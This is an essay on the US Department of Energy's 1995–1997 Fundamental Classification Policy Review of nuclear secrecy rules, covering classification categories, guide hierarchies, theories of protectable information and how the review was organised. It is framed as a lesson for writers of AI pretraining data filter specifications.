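# The Department of Energy's Fundamental Classification Policy Review and the Periodic Revision of Secrecy Rules

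## How nuclear secrecy worked before the 1995 review

The Fundamental Classification Policy Review examined all the nuclear information that the US Department of Energy (DOE) kept secret. DOE builds and maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and by law it decides which facts about them the public may learn. Between 1995 and 1997, a group of scientists and officials led by Albert Narath, an executive at the defence company Lockheed Martin, went through the department's secrecy rules and proposed which facts to release and which to guard more closely. DOE's *Annual Report on the Restricted Data Program* (2001) called the project the first comprehensive review of government secrecy policy on nuclear weapons since 1946.

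The record of that review has lately become useful to people who write rules for AI training data. A pretraining data filter removes chosen documents from the text on which an AI model is first trained, and a filter specification is the written set of rules for what to remove. People who write these specifications face a problem that DOE knew well. A few experts describe dangerous knowledge in general terms, and other people or machines apply the description to millions of documents while the knowledge spreads and the threats change. DOE had dealt with this problem for half a century when it reviewed its rules, and it published a good deal about what it found.

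### Four categories of protected information

The Department of Energy protected four categories of information, which Narath's group described in the *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997). Each category has its own legal basis and rule about who may lift the protection.

| Category | What it covers | How information enters it | Who may release it |
|---|---|---|---|
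| Restricted Data | Design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons; production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain kinds of uranium); use of that material to produce energy | Automatically, under the Atomic Energy Act | The Secretary of Energy, or an official acting for the Secretary |
| Formerly Restricted Data | Mainly the military use of nuclear weapons | DOE and the Department of Defense jointly move it out of Restricted Data | The two departments jointly |
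| National Security Information | Military plans, intelligence, foreign relations and similar matters | An authorised official decides, under a presidential executive order | Within DOE, the official who made the decision or the head of the classification office |
| Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information | Unclassified but sensitive details of nuclear facilities, materials and security | DOE designates it, under the Atomic Energy Act | A DOE controlling official |

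Restricted Data is called "born classified" because Congress defined it as "all data" on the subjects it listed, so anything that fits the definition is secret from the moment it exists, without any official's decision. The rule also applies outside the government. An engineer at a private company who worked out a weapon-design fact unaided would hold what officials call "private Restricted Data". The provision was controversial, but the Department of Energy reported in its *Classification Policy Study* (1993) that the government had applied it successfully in a number of cases.

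Apart from foreign government information and some intelligence, National Security Information is, by contrast, open until an authorised official judges that disclosure would damage national security. Under the executive order that President Clinton issued in April 1995, the official must also try to name a date or event at which the secrecy ends. Restricted Data has no end date and stays secret until DOE determines, as the Atomic Energy Act requires, that publication would pose no "undue risk to the common defense and security". At the time, the law did not let DOE reverse such a release, and Narath's group would ask Congress to remove this limit.

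Both systems use the same three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, for information whose unauthorized disclosure could cause damage, serious damage and exceptionally grave damage to national security, respectively. A person needs a clearance for the right level and a "need to know", meaning a work-related reason to see the particular information.

Formerly Restricted Data is still secret, despite its name. It includes information such as the size of the weapons stockpile and where the weapons are. If DOE and the Department of Defense disagree about a release, the Act leaves the decision to the President, but in practice a disagreement could go unresolved. The 1992 study proposed releasing the fact and the explosive yield of every US nuclear test. DOE published a full list of tests. However, the National Academies reported in *A Description of the Current System*, a chapter of a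 book on DOE's secrecy rules, that in 1995 DOE had still not reached agreement with the Department of Defense on the yields of tests after 1962.

Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information dates from the Reagan years. DOE may share it with people who need it, such as police officers without clearances, but not with the general public. Critics thought the concept vague and open to abuse, according to *Democratizing the U.S. Department of Energy*, a late-1990s lecture published by Harvard's Belfer Center.

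### From national policy to the mark on a page

The Act alone did not give enough detail for people to mark documents correctly, so DOE turned it into working rules through classification guides. These are official lists of topics, each covering one kind of fact and giving its classification status, its level and how long it stays secret.

The guides formed a hierarchy under the Atomic Energy Act, the executive order and the government's national security policy. DOE translated these into a single policy guide. In the June 1993 edition, DOE set out fifteen general policy statements and asked officials to balance four aims: defence and nonproliferation, peaceful uses of atomic energy, public access to environmental and health information, and the transfer of technology to American companies. More than 50 headquarters guides sat below the policy guide, many of them programme guides for work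 that involved several field offices or another agency. Field offices and contractors wrote about 800 local guides, each with detailed instructions for one site or technical area, and DOE approved them before use. DOE issued bulletins to clarify or extend a guide between editions.

Derivative classifiers, at the bottom of the chain, marked documents by applying a guide and made no new secrecy decisions. The National Academies counted about 5,000 people at DOE and its contractors with formal authority to decide whether a document was secret. As of 2000, DOE's requirements for derivative classifiers included half a day to 14 weeks of classroom training, a general test, and a practical test on the guides they would use. Their authority lapsed after three years unless they passed another practical test.

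A topic might look like the following. The depot and the guide are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Topic number | 4.2.1 |
| Information | The date on which Pinewood Depot will change the locks on its outer gates |
| Level | Confidential |
| Category | National Security Information |
| Duration | Until the depot has finished the work |
| Note | The fact that the depot changes its locks from time to time is unclassified |

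The topic concerns a fact, and the classifier has to determine whether a document contains it. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995), which includes the National Academies' chapter, separates deciding which facts are classified from checking documents for them. A memo that gave the date would be Confidential until the new locks were in place, but a memo that only complained about rusty locks would need no marking. If the date appeared once in a forty-page report on the depot's drains, DOE would usually mark the whole report Confidential, because it generally gave a document the highest classification level of anything inside it.

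By the mid-1990s all information about the environmental and health effects of DOE's work was unclassified in principle, but the public could not read much of it because it was in documents that also contained secrets. A reviewer had to go through each document before release. The National Research Council cited a DOE estimate from February 1995 that the department held about 280 million classified pages, including copies. That was ten times the figure DOE had given in December 1993, which suggests that the department had little idea how much classified material it held.

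The hierarchy was also slow. A change in national policy generally had to pass through the policy guide, then the programme guide, then the local guide before a classifier at a plant applied it. Even then it affected only new documents, because old markings stayed in place until someone reviewed the document. A page correctly classified in 1955 could therefore remain classified decades after DOE had released every fact on it.

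### How the guides ordinarily changed

DOE had ways to correct its rules. The Technical Evaluation Panel, its main scientific advisory group on secrecy, considered items submitted for release and recommended changes to policy. It had taken over this work in 1978 from a standing committee of senior reviewers with origins in 1946.

DOE judged each proposed release against a fixed list of considerations. It assessed how far the information would help an adversary build a first weapon, improve an existing one, counter American weapons or produce nuclear material, and how much time and money the adversary would need to obtain it independently. It also considered the state of the art at home and abroad. The considerations favouring release were the benefit to public health, the environment and commerce, the burden of secrecy on DOE's own programmes, and the damage to its credibility if it kept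 protecting information that did not warrant secrecy. Effects on foreign relations could favour either release or secrecy.

Appraisal teams from headquarters visited field offices only to check whether classifiers were following the guides. In 2000, when such visits normally took place every two years, the teams went to four offices, held 177 interviews, read about 1,600 documents and identified 32 deficiencies. Appraisers would not flag a topic that no longer served its purpose if everyone applied it correctly.

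Document reviews were the remaining mechanism. A Freedom of Information Act request, a lawsuit or a question from Congress would lead a reviewer to compare an old document with the current guides. These reviews found errors only in documents someone had asked about, and an answer could take years. In June 1994 DOE headquarters had 812 open requests and the field offices had another 450, and 82 of them dated from the 1980s.

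Section 142 of the Act obliges DOE to keep Restricted Data and the guides under "continuous review" to find what it can release. But officials had incentives to keep information secret. In *Context*, another chapter of the 1995 book, the National Academies described a "ratchet effect": officials can later release information they wrongly kept secret, but may never recover information they wrongly released. Staff also drew status from access to information that others could not see. Narath's group thought the department had devised its mechanisms for "slowly evolving Cold War policy", and for that purpose they were probably adequate.

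### Where the lines ran, 1945 to 1990

During the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, essentially everything was secret. The first release, a large one, was a technical history of the project by Henry Smyth. President Truman cleared it on 9 August 1945, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, and newspapers carried excerpts three days later. Scientists and contractors then flooded the Army with requests to publish their own wartime work.

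In November 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked Richard Tolman, dean of the graduate school at the California Institute of Technology, to help set a declassification policy. Tolman's committee, whose members included Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, listed the project's research and production subjects and sorted them into information to release at once, information whose release would serve the national welfare and long-term security, and information to keep secret. The policy appeared in March 1946 as the *Declassification Guide for Responsible Reviewers*, some months before Congress created the category of Restricted Data. Four senior scientists then applied it to documents and released about 500 by the end of the year, which outside scientists dismissed as insignificant. The later system divided the work in the same way, with experts writing the topics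 and reviewers matching documents to them.

The Atomic Energy Commission, DOE's predecessor, came into existence in January 1947 and built its own system on this work. It released mostly basic science until the mid-1950s, when the emphasis moved to commerce. At the United Nations in 1953, President Eisenhower proposed spreading the peaceful uses of atomic energy, and in 1954 Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act so that industry could take part. According to the Belfer Center lecture, the government had released all data on civilian nuclear power by 1959.

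Some of these releases later looked less wise. In the 1950s the Commission declassified the calutron, an early machine for separating uranium isotopes, because it thought no other country would use anything so inefficient and because Denmark had already built one and described it publicly. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq was using calutrons in its weapons programme. The Commission had also released the technology for reprocessing reactor fuel, and India obtained the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from reprocessed fuel. India also had foreign help, including a Canadian reactor, so the release was at most one of several causes.

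In the 1970s and 1980s the Cold War prevented most releases of information about weapons and isotope separation. Presidents could change the rules for National Security Information by executive order. President Carter's 1978 order required officials in doubt to choose the lower marking, while President Reagan's 1982 order required them to choose the higher one until a review settled the matter. These orders did not cover Restricted Data. DOE had little reason to release weapons information unless secrecy interfered with its own operations, and it later described most of its decisions as ad hoc responses to particular needs of the weapons complex. By 1993 DOE estimated that it had released about half of all classified nuclear information, though this figure is hard to interpret because information has no natural unit.

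### Why a full review came

By 1990 the reasons for keeping many topics secret had changed. The system had been directed at the Soviet Union, which was withdrawing from its rivalry with the United States. The National Research Council's committee pointed out that this change justified loosening some rules and tightening others. Soviet designers had no use for old American designs, but a country trying to build its first weapon might be able to build them. No such country, however, could threaten the United States by learning the size of its stockpile of nuclear material. Officials could not tell which rules to loosen and which to tighten without reviewing each one.

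By the 1970s, industry and universities around the world were working on lasers and computing in areas that had once belonged to the weapons laboratories, and by the 1990s the basic principles of nuclear weapons were in the open literature. It was difficult to establish how much the remaining secrecy achieved. The National Academies noted that UN inspectors in Iraq had found an extensive weapons enterprise but no evidence of significant knowledge of American Restricted Data. The Academies called this gratifying but said it gave little guidance on how well the classification system worked overall.

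The domestic pressure came mainly from concern about pollution. In the late 1980s, government investigations revealed serious contamination and safety failures at the weapons plants. Communities near the sites wanted to know what had leaked, and states wanted documents for the cleanup. But the composition of some of the waste was secret because it could indicate what materials the weapons contained. The classification system also had direct costs of close to $100 million a year.

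In March 1990, DOE's Under Secretary ordered a study of whether existing classification policies would be adequate for the coming decade. A four-person working group led by Ray Pollock consulted more than 200 others, including weapon designers, intelligence experts, environmentalists and civil liberties groups. DOE's naval reactors office declined to take part. The group finished in July 1992, and DOE released the study in September 1993. The study relies mostly on opinion, as its charter had anticipated. Many of those interviewed believed that DOE classified too much, but they disagreed on what it should release, and some wanted tighter rules.

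Pollock's group proposed a "comprehensive, top-to-bottom review" of nuclear weapon information, with some participants from outside the government, rather than trying to settle the status of individual facts itself. It suggested repeating the review at reasonable intervals, such as every six years. It also recommended keeping Restricted Data as a separate legal category, with amendments.

Hazel O'Leary, who became Secretary of Energy in 1993, took up the proposal. On 7 December 1993 she announced the Openness Initiative, a programme to release information and rebuild public trust in the department. She disclosed that the government had kept a fifth of all US nuclear tests secret, including some that had released radiation into the environment. She also published figures on plutonium production, the locations of part of the plutonium stockpile, key information about fusion energy, and the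 amount of mercury used in weapons production. DOE then held 28 public meetings, and more than 1,000 people responded.

O'Leary included a full review of the guides in the initiative. DOE wanted new general criteria, a re-examination of the detailed guides against those criteria, faster ways to update and issue guides, and a procedure for reviewing the policy periodically. In February 1995 the Under Secretary asked Narath by letter to lead the work and gave him twelve months.

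## What kinds of information secrecy can protect

Narath's group first had to decide which facts secrecy could protect. It used the term "protectability" for how well secrecy can, in practice, keep information from an adversary. A fact may be very important to national security and still have low protectability because other people can work it out for themselves.

The group took its theory from Arvin Quist, who wrote a manual on classification for DOE's uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In one chapter, *Subjective and Objective Secrets* (1993), Quist traced the central idea to the physicist Louis Ridenour, who told a Senate committee in 1946 that people were using the word "secret" for two different things. If Ridenour thought of a number and kept it to himself, nobody could learn it unless he told them. If he knew a physical measurement that mattered for building a bomb and kept it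 secret, other scientists could still make the measurement themselves.

### Subjective, objective and technical information

Subjective information records what people have decided or intend to do, such as a military plan or the date on which a car company will announce a new model. Rivals cannot discover that date by research, because the company chose it and could have chosen another. The date can therefore stay completely secret as long as the company controls who knows it, and the secrecy ends with the announcement. An official who classifies such information can often mark the document with the date its secrecy will end. In a later chapter of the manual, *Security Classification of Information*, Quist gave the example of nuclear material shipments, whose times and routes DOE could generally declassify once the material had arrived.

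Subjective secrets are easy to steal, however. Quist pointed out that a thief can convey one in a few words and needs no training to understand it. The main offsetting advantage is that the owner can change a leaked plan at almost the last moment.

Objective information consists of facts of nature, such as the temperature at which a particular alloy melts. Everyone who measures such a fact correctly will get the same answer, so it can stay secret only until somebody else asks the question and has the means to answer it, which may take a long time. Narath's group thought that results from nuclear explosions were very protectable in practice, although in theory others could obtain them independently. It also thought a breakthrough was easier to protect than one more result in an established line of research. Objective secrets are harder to steal than a secret such as a date, because explaining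 them usually takes a long report and an expert reader.

Technical information covers the methods, processes and devices that put facts of nature to use. One example is the recipe for Coca-Cola, which Quist listed as a trade secret. A rival trying to reproduce the drink might succeed quickly, fail for decades, or invent a different recipe that customers liked just as well. Narath's group concluded that a method can often be kept secret longer than a fact of nature, because there may be no single answer for a methodical rival to find. But it warned that estimates of how long a method will stay secret are unreliable. A clever adversary may find another cheap way to get the same result, in which case keeping the method secret protects very little.

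Quist recognised only two kinds of information. He treated technical information as part of objective information because officials faced similar problems in classifying both. The Department of Energy's report on the review treats technical information as a third kind, between the other two, which is closer to what Ridenour had written in 1945. This distinction matters when officials estimate how long a secret will last. They can ask how much time and money an adversary would need to discover a fact of nature, but that question may have no useful answer for a method.

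### Outside research, leaks and old designs

Objective and technical information becomes harder to protect as outside knowledge grows, because other people can discover it. A classification officer could not detect this change from DOE's files alone, so Narath's group held that the credibility of classification depended on continually following the progress of outside researchers.

In *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government*, Quist explained that an official deciding whether secrecy can protect information has to establish whether the government has the power to control it, whether adversaries already know it, and whether they could easily get it by calculation, small experiments or taking apart a product. Reading the journals is not enough, because results often circulate informally for many months before they appear in print. Quist advised officials to consult experts, who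 hear about unpublished work, and intelligence agencies, which may know what other governments keep secret.

He also rated how complete and accurate these sources were likely to be, in a table headed *Information needed by classifiers about dissemination of knowledge*. He rated experts' knowledge of published work very high. He rated their knowledge of unpublished work high for the United States, medium for friendly countries and low for unfriendly ones, and their knowledge of how much unfriendly countries knew about unpublished American work very low. Officials thus know least about the countries from which they most want to keep information. In the chapter of *Security Classification of Information* on weighing risks, Quist took a solution from trade secret law. Officials should presume that an adversary does not have the information unless there is adequate proof that it does. This is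 cautious, but it makes officials' ignorance of what an adversary knows a reason for secrecy.

A fact that several countries know stays secret only while all of them protect it. In 1960 the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany informally agreed to control information on separating uranium isotopes with gas centrifuges. Narath's group thought that agreed standards among the nuclear powers might be the best way to protect the results of nuclear tests.

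Narath's group did not think DOE should release everything that has leaked. A leak may reach only some adversaries, and those it reaches may not believe it. Suppose three versions of the cola recipe are in circulation. A rival has to test all three and cannot be sure that any is genuine. If the company confirms the second version, it saves the rival that work, even though it has published nothing new. Quist reported that, for this reason, DOE would neither confirm nor deny statements about classified subjects in the open literature.

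The argument for secrecy weakens as a fact becomes common knowledge. The National Research Council's committee concluded that public availability should be an important consideration but not the overriding one. DOE took a similar position in its regulation on nuclear secrecy, *10 C.F.R. Part 1045* (1997), which required officials to consider whether a fact was so widely known that classifying it would cast doubt on the credibility of the classification system.

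The National Research Council noted that a simple old design might even be more useful than a modern one to a country building its first nuclear weapon. Narath's group went further and wrote that there is no such thing as an obsolete nuclear weapon design. But it regarded information on retired military reactor programmes as generally obsolete, and wanted to keep it secret only if it had a bearing on current programmes. The two positions are compatible because even a primitive weapon would be a grave threat in the hands of a new nuclear state or a terrorist group, while an abandoned reactor project would probably add little to anyone's military strength.

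### From four aims to one reason

Under DOE's existing policy, officials were to balance four aims, one of which was defence and nonproliferation. The first consideration on their list for proposed releases was the benefit to the American programme. Information that nobody had a use for could therefore stay secret by default.

Narath's group proposed a single test, under which classification had to rest on "explainable judgments of identifiable risk to national security and no other reason". The government must be able to name a harm and explain how disclosure could lead to it. If it cannot, the information should be public unless another law restricts it, and no one has to show that releasing it would be useful. The test was hard to reconcile with the rule that Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning classified from the moment it exists, so the group asked Congress to limit the category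 to data that the Secretary of Energy designates.

The test is one of 11 general principles, and three others also limit secrecy. DOE should give the public complete, accurate and timely information and classify only what requires protection. It must never use classification to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, to prevent embarrassment or to restrain competition. It may classify environmental, safety and health information only when national security clearly outweighs the public's need to know.

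Another three principles concern the rules. Classification policy must be clearly tied to national policy and understandable to the public, guidance must be unambiguous and traceable to the policy, and officials must review both periodically. One principle requires DOE to honour treaties and not to obstruct authorised cooperation with other countries. The remaining three are warnings against releasing too much. A leak is not necessarily a reason to declassify, technology that is obsolete by American standards may still help terrorists and proliferators, and DOE can be open about basic science and still classify the technology that applies it.

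The group added ten principles for particular areas:

| Area | Number | What the principles require |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | Concentrate on information that would materially help proliferators, terrorists or saboteurs, significantly improve a weapon capability, or expose a significant weakness in American weapons; use secrecy to help prevent unauthorised use; guard detailed designs, test data and evidence of which approaches work; leave basic science open unless there is a compelling reason not to; recognise that secrecy can delay a first-generation weapon but not prevent it |
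| Production of nuclear materials | 1 | Classify information that could materially help a proliferator to produce them |
| Military reactors | 2 | Protect information that would help adversaries to exploit weaknesses in American systems or significantly improve their own; keep information on retired programmes secret only if it applies to current ones |
| Safeguards and security | 2 | Decide by assessing risk; protect information that could lead to the theft of a weapon or nuclear material, to sabotage, or to harm to the health and safety of employees or the public |

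Many of these principles depend on words of degree, such as "materially" and "significantly". The principles limit the reasons an official can give for secrecy, but the official still has to decide how much help to an adversary is too much.

### Whether the benefits of release should count

The National Research Council's committee reported in July 1995, while Narath's group was at work. Both groups thought the burden of proof should fall on whoever wanted secrecy, but they differed over what to do once somebody had identified a risk. The committee wanted DOE to classify information only if the damage to national security clearly outweighed both the public interest in disclosure and the costs of trying to prevent disclosure. It called this a change from "risk avoidance" to "risk management", terms it took from a government commission on security.

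Suppose that Pinewood Depot, the invented site in the sample guide topic, keeps the number of its guards secret. An official can explain that a thief who knew the number could plan a break-in slightly better. Meanwhile, local people are debating whether the depot should close, and guards are the largest item in its budget. The depot must also pay for clearances for everyone who works on its accounts.

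Under the rule that Narath's group proposed, the number may stay secret because the risk is identifiable, an official can explain it, and it concerns security. The number's value to the debate does not affect the decision. Under the committee's rule, the depot should publish the number, because a slight advantage to a thief does not clearly outweigh an informed debate and the cost of the clearances.

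Both the group's rule and the committee's favour release if nobody can name a risk, and both normally favour secrecy if the risk is grave. They differ when the risk is real but small and the public has a good use for the information. In that case the group's rule is more restrictive, though it sounds more open because it requires no justification for release.

The group adopted Quist's theory but not his rule for making decisions. Quist thought officials should weigh risks against benefits, with stricter standards for more important subjects. If the uncertainties were too large for either side to clearly prevail, he would keep the status quo, which for Restricted Data meant secrecy. The group and the committee would both release such information unless somebody could identify a reason to keep it secret.

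The best argument for the committee's rule is that secrecy always has drawbacks, so a rule that does not account for them will protect many secrets that are not worth keeping. The Department of Energy's 1992 study had already recommended a formal method for estimating the direct and indirect costs of classification when officials decided whether a release posed undue risk.

The case against weighing benefits is partly practical, since officials who specialise in weapons may not be good judges of what a public debate needs. Quist also described what followed President Carter's 1978 order, which told officials to weigh the public interest in some declassification decisions. According to the government, judges in Freedom of Information Act cases became willing to second-guess officials on whether disclosure would damage national security. President Reagan's 1982 order dropped the requirement,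 though the government maintained that officials would still routinely weigh competing interests.

Narath's group also had to weigh benefits. Its principle on environmental, safety and health information is a balancing test, and the group described the classification of scientific information as a matter of "informed balance". In discussing weapon science, it argued that open exchange would let the laboratories draw on research elsewhere and help them recruit scientists, who want recognition from their peers. Ridenour had made a related argument in 1945, which he called "security by achievement": the United States would stay ahead in science by letting its own researchers talk freely, even if others could listen.

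DOE's 1997 regulation combined the two approaches. Officials could classify information as Restricted Data only if they could identify and describe an undue risk, but they also had to consider six criteria, including the benefit of publication to the public welfare. In the depot case, the official would at least have to consider the debate about closure. This seems better than either rule alone, since it requires a definite risk but does not oblige officials to keep information secret merely because they can identify a risk.

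### Whether doubt should favour secrecy

In its chapter on weapon science and design, Narath's group advised officials to use experienced judgement about whether information would be useful to adversaries and "to err on the side of protection rather than disclosure". This looks like a return to the old practice. An official can nearly always imagine how a fact might help an adversary. If officials resolve doubt in favour of secrecy, they can withhold information because of an imagined risk rather than an identified one, and anyone seeking its release has to prove that release would be safe. The National Research Council had criticised DOE for erring on the side of caution and had said that the department should now question that balance.

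The best reply is that whether anyone can name an adversary and a way the information would help it is a separate question from how much it would help. The group's advice was about usefulness, so it applies to the second question. Doubt about the size of a known risk would favour secrecy, but DOE would still release the information if nobody could name a risk. Caution also makes sense for weapon designs because DOE cannot take back a mistaken release. For basic science, by contrast, the group wanted a compelling reason before DOE classified anything.

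This reply makes the rule defensible in principle, but only if officials keep the two questions separate. The group advised using professional judgement "at each step", which makes it easy for officials to answer both questions from a general sense of unease. Requiring them to write down the risk would help, because others could then check whether it was more than a vague worry.

DOE's 1997 regulation handled doubt more clearly. It told officials not to classify information if there was significant doubt about the need to. It also listed subjects, including detailed weapon designs, that they should presume to be classified unless the criteria indicated otherwise. Officials could therefore presume information was classified only if it fell under one of those subjects, not whenever they felt unsure.

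### How much time secrecy buys

Quist's theory helps an official judge who could discover a fact, but not how soon they will. He described classification as a way to gain time, which ends when somebody discovers the information independently, discloses it by accident, leaks or steals it, or officially releases it. The estimates he collected in the chapter on duration in *Security Classification of Information* differ widely. In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, thought it unlikely that classified information would remain secure for as long as five years, and more reasonable to assume that others would learn it in as little as one. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research in the Second World War, thought that such claims contradicted the facts, and cited a method of detecting submarines that the United States had kept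 secret.

Neither estimate distinguishes between kinds of information, and Bush's evidence is a single success. John Foster, a former head of research at the Department of Defense, said in 1974 that no formula could determine how many years to keep a particular item classified, because too much depended on technology, intelligence and political events.

Quist tried to express part of the problem as an equation for the probability that an unauthorised disclosure will carry a secret to an adversary. The inputs include the number of people who know the secret, how many communications each makes, how many copies exist, how many unauthorised people receive each communication, and the chance that one of those recipients will pass it on. The probability rises in proportion to the number of people who know. For conversations that outsiders might overhear, it also seems to rise with the square of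 that number, because the number of possible conversations grows with the number of pairs of colleagues.

The equation gives a good reason to tell fewer people, but it cannot be used to calculate a date. Quist could estimate some terms for general types of disclosure, such as spying, and others only for particular cases. The equation also leaves out independent discovery, which is the main limit on how long scientific information can stay secret.

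The slow spread of nuclear weapons is also weak evidence of how many years, if any, classifying a particular topic delayed other countries. DOE's 1992 study concluded that the weapons had not spread faster mainly because some countries with the technical ability to build them had decided not to. Other countries had made progress through foreign aid, purchases, espionage, training abroad and hiring foreign experts, as well as through published literature. Quist added that a country that knows a method still needs the industrial skills and materials to use it, and governments have to restrict those by other means, such as export controls.

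## How the 1995–1997 review was organised

The test that Narath's group proposed still had to be applied to the existing guides, which held thousands of topics. DOE's ordinary procedure was too narrow for this. According to the Department of Energy's *Analysis of Declassification Efforts* (1996), the Technical Evaluation Panel considered proposals for release every two years, so it reviewed only topics that someone had proposed. The new review was to cover all the information in DOE's care.

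The review relied on expert judgement. Nobody could test a recommendation by releasing a secret and watching what happened, so how much weight the results deserve depends on who the experts were and how they worked.

### The plan and the people

Charles Curtis, the Under Secretary of Energy, asked Narath to lead the review in a letter of 13 February 1995. Narath was then president of Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three national weapons laboratories, and moved to Lockheed Martin during the review. The letter and a memo that followed two weeks later are in the Department of Energy's *Appendix A to the Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997). DOE planned a group of about 50 technical and policy experts, most of them from its own nuclear weapons complex, divided into seven working groups. Each would have a chair and about six members, including a senior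 classification expert in the subject. According to the memo, members could also come from universities and industry, but the only sources it listed for nominations were DOE offices, the weapons laboratories, classification officers in the complex and the Department of Defense.

The group grew well beyond the plan. In its 2001 annual report the Department of Energy counted more than 80 senior professionals from the DOE complex and the Department of Defense. The roster in the Department of Energy's *Appendix K to the Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) is longer still, with 90 names after removing repeats. The working groups ranged from 8 to 17 people:

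| Working group | Chair's employer | People listed |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon design | Los Alamos National Laboratory | 10 |
| Weapon science | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 13 |
| Weaponization (the features that make a weapon safe and reliable in use) | Sandia National Laboratories | 16 |
| Weapons production and military use | DOE | 17 |
| Nuclear materials production | Los Alamos National Laboratory | 11 |
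| Military reactors | Joint Chiefs of Staff | 8 |
| Safeguards and security | Sandia National Laboratories | 11 |

Of the 90 people, 38 worked at the three weapons laboratories, 18 for the Department of Defense or the armed services, 15 in DOE's offices and 11 for the contractors that ran the production plants. Six came from DynMeridian, a company in Arlington, Virginia. The other two were Narath and a NASA official. The roster lists nobody as affiliated with a university or a public interest group.

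A steering group directed the work. Its members included Narath, his deputy Glen Otey (also from Sandia) and the working group chairs. DOE's Office of Declassification organised the review and supplied staff.

### From the first meeting to the published report

The steering group first met in Washington on 16 March 1995 and heard from O'Leary and invited speakers. It then wrote interim principles and divided the 50 or so headquarters guides among the working groups. Writing the principles first was sensible, because a panel that sets its criteria after looking at the topics can fit them to conclusions it already favours. These principles were interim, though, so the group could still change them.

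The Department of Energy reported that the working groups' subjects deliberately overlapped somewhat because many study areas depended on one another. A fact about a material, for example, might matter to both weapon design and production. The overlap let more than one group review some topics, but most of the benefit depended on how the groups handled disagreements, and DOE's report describes only regular steering group meetings to monitor progress, consider new issues and coordinate the work.

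| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 February 1995 | Curtis asks Narath to lead the review |
| 16 March 1995 | First meeting of the steering group |
| 2 May 1995 | All the working groups meet together, and detailed work begins |
| 5 July 1995 | Deadline for the first round of written comments |
| 28 July 1995 | Public meeting in Oakland, California |
| 6 February 1996 | DOE releases a draft report |
| 29 February 1996 | Deadline for comments on the draft |
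| 15 January 1997 | Date of the final report |
| October or December 1997 | DOE issues the unclassified version |

The cover of the unclassified version gives October 1997 as its date of issue, while DOE's 2001 annual report gives December.

The group produced its draft less than eleven months after its first meeting, roughly on the twelve-month schedule DOE had set, although DOE called the draft a snapshot and expected some research to continue through March 1996. In the notice announcing the draft, *Office of Nonproliferation and National Security; Fundamental Classification Policy Review* (1996), DOE promised a final report in April 1996, but other agencies were still reviewing the draft that December. The public received the final version more than two and a half years after the first meeting.

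Most of the overrun therefore seems to have come from seeking agreement outside the group. Some of this was unavoidable, because DOE could not release Formerly Restricted Data without the Department of Defense's agreement. Having 18 defence and military staff on the review did not prevent the delay, because they could contribute their knowledge but could not commit their departments to a recommendation.

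In its February 1995 memo, DOE warned that writing new guides would take "a major multiyear effort", but a year later it expected implementation to take about one year.

### What the public could do

Curtis told Narath that the review needed to seek out citizens' views to have "maximum credibility". Members of the public could send written comments, fill in questionnaires and attend meetings, and DOE videotaped the two public sessions so that people working on the review could watch them. The public could not join the working groups, whose members all needed security clearances. The groups' main job was to find the boundary between what DOE could publish and what it had to protect, and they could not do this without discussing secret information.

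The public had little time to comment. The Department of Energy's *Office of Nonproliferation and National Security; Fundamental Review of Classification Policy* (1995), a Federal Register notice dated 20 June, asked for written comments by 5 July. It also mentioned a public meeting, tentatively in late August, which DOE held in July instead. The public had three weeks to comment on the draft report. However, DOE had been holding meetings about its wider openness programme for 18 months before the review began, and it wrote directly to people it knew to be interested.

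The Department of Energy (DOE) logged 768 comments, which it summarised in *Appendix B to the Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997). Staff split each submission by subject, so one long letter could count several times, and the percentages measure how often a subject came up rather than how many people held a view. About 31 per cent of the comments concerned access to information. People complained that Freedom of Information Act requests took too long, and they asked DOE to publish clear rules on what was secret and lists of what it had recently released. Some suggested using artificial intelligence to speed up document review.

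The first comments proposed releasing everything at least 30 years old, the size of nuclear material stockpiles, scientific theory, and all information on the environment, safety and health. Other commenters wanted the number of weapons and the cost of weapons programmes released. A few opposed the review altogether. One asked whether it was wise to release weapons information after the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995.

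Nearly everyone agreed that DOE should keep protecting weapon designs and the technology for producing nuclear material. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist and former director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, said that "very high fences" should stay around the most sensitive subjects and that DOE should lift restrictions on a large volume of less sensitive material. The National Research Council committee used a similar phrase, "high fences around narrow areas". DOE's outside advisers on openness (Meserve, Albright and colleagues, 1997) argued that employees who see the rules applied to trivial information may underestimate the need to follow them strictly, and that protecting too much information spreads money and effort thinly.

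Narath's group accepted the theme of high fences and recommended stricter protection for the most sensitive topics. But accepting the theme did not settle which topics to protect. A peace group and a weapon designer could both have endorsed Panofsky's sentence while disagreeing about whether the size of the stockpile should be classified. The working groups decided such questions in closed sessions.

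Outsiders could not follow much of the reasoning afterwards either. DOE explained that the argument for or against a release was often itself classified, so its published summaries might seem "terse or incomplete". It withheld the full reports on weapon design and weapon science, the list of topics needing more protection, and the summary of the 62 topics the group proposed to release. Readers of the public version can assess the general principles but can check only some of the decisions against them.

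The public had more opportunity to contribute to this review than to later ones. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, noted in *Secrecy System to Undergo “Thoughtful Scrutiny”* (2016) that DOE took public comments at the beginning and end of this review, while the instructions for the later reviews made no explicit provision for public participation.

### The naval reactors review

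The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, which DOE and the Navy run jointly to design and maintain the reactors in American warships, was already reviewing its own classification rules when Narath's review began. The working group on military reactors left those rules alone, but it exchanged draft reports with the naval staff and judged the naval results consistent with its own.

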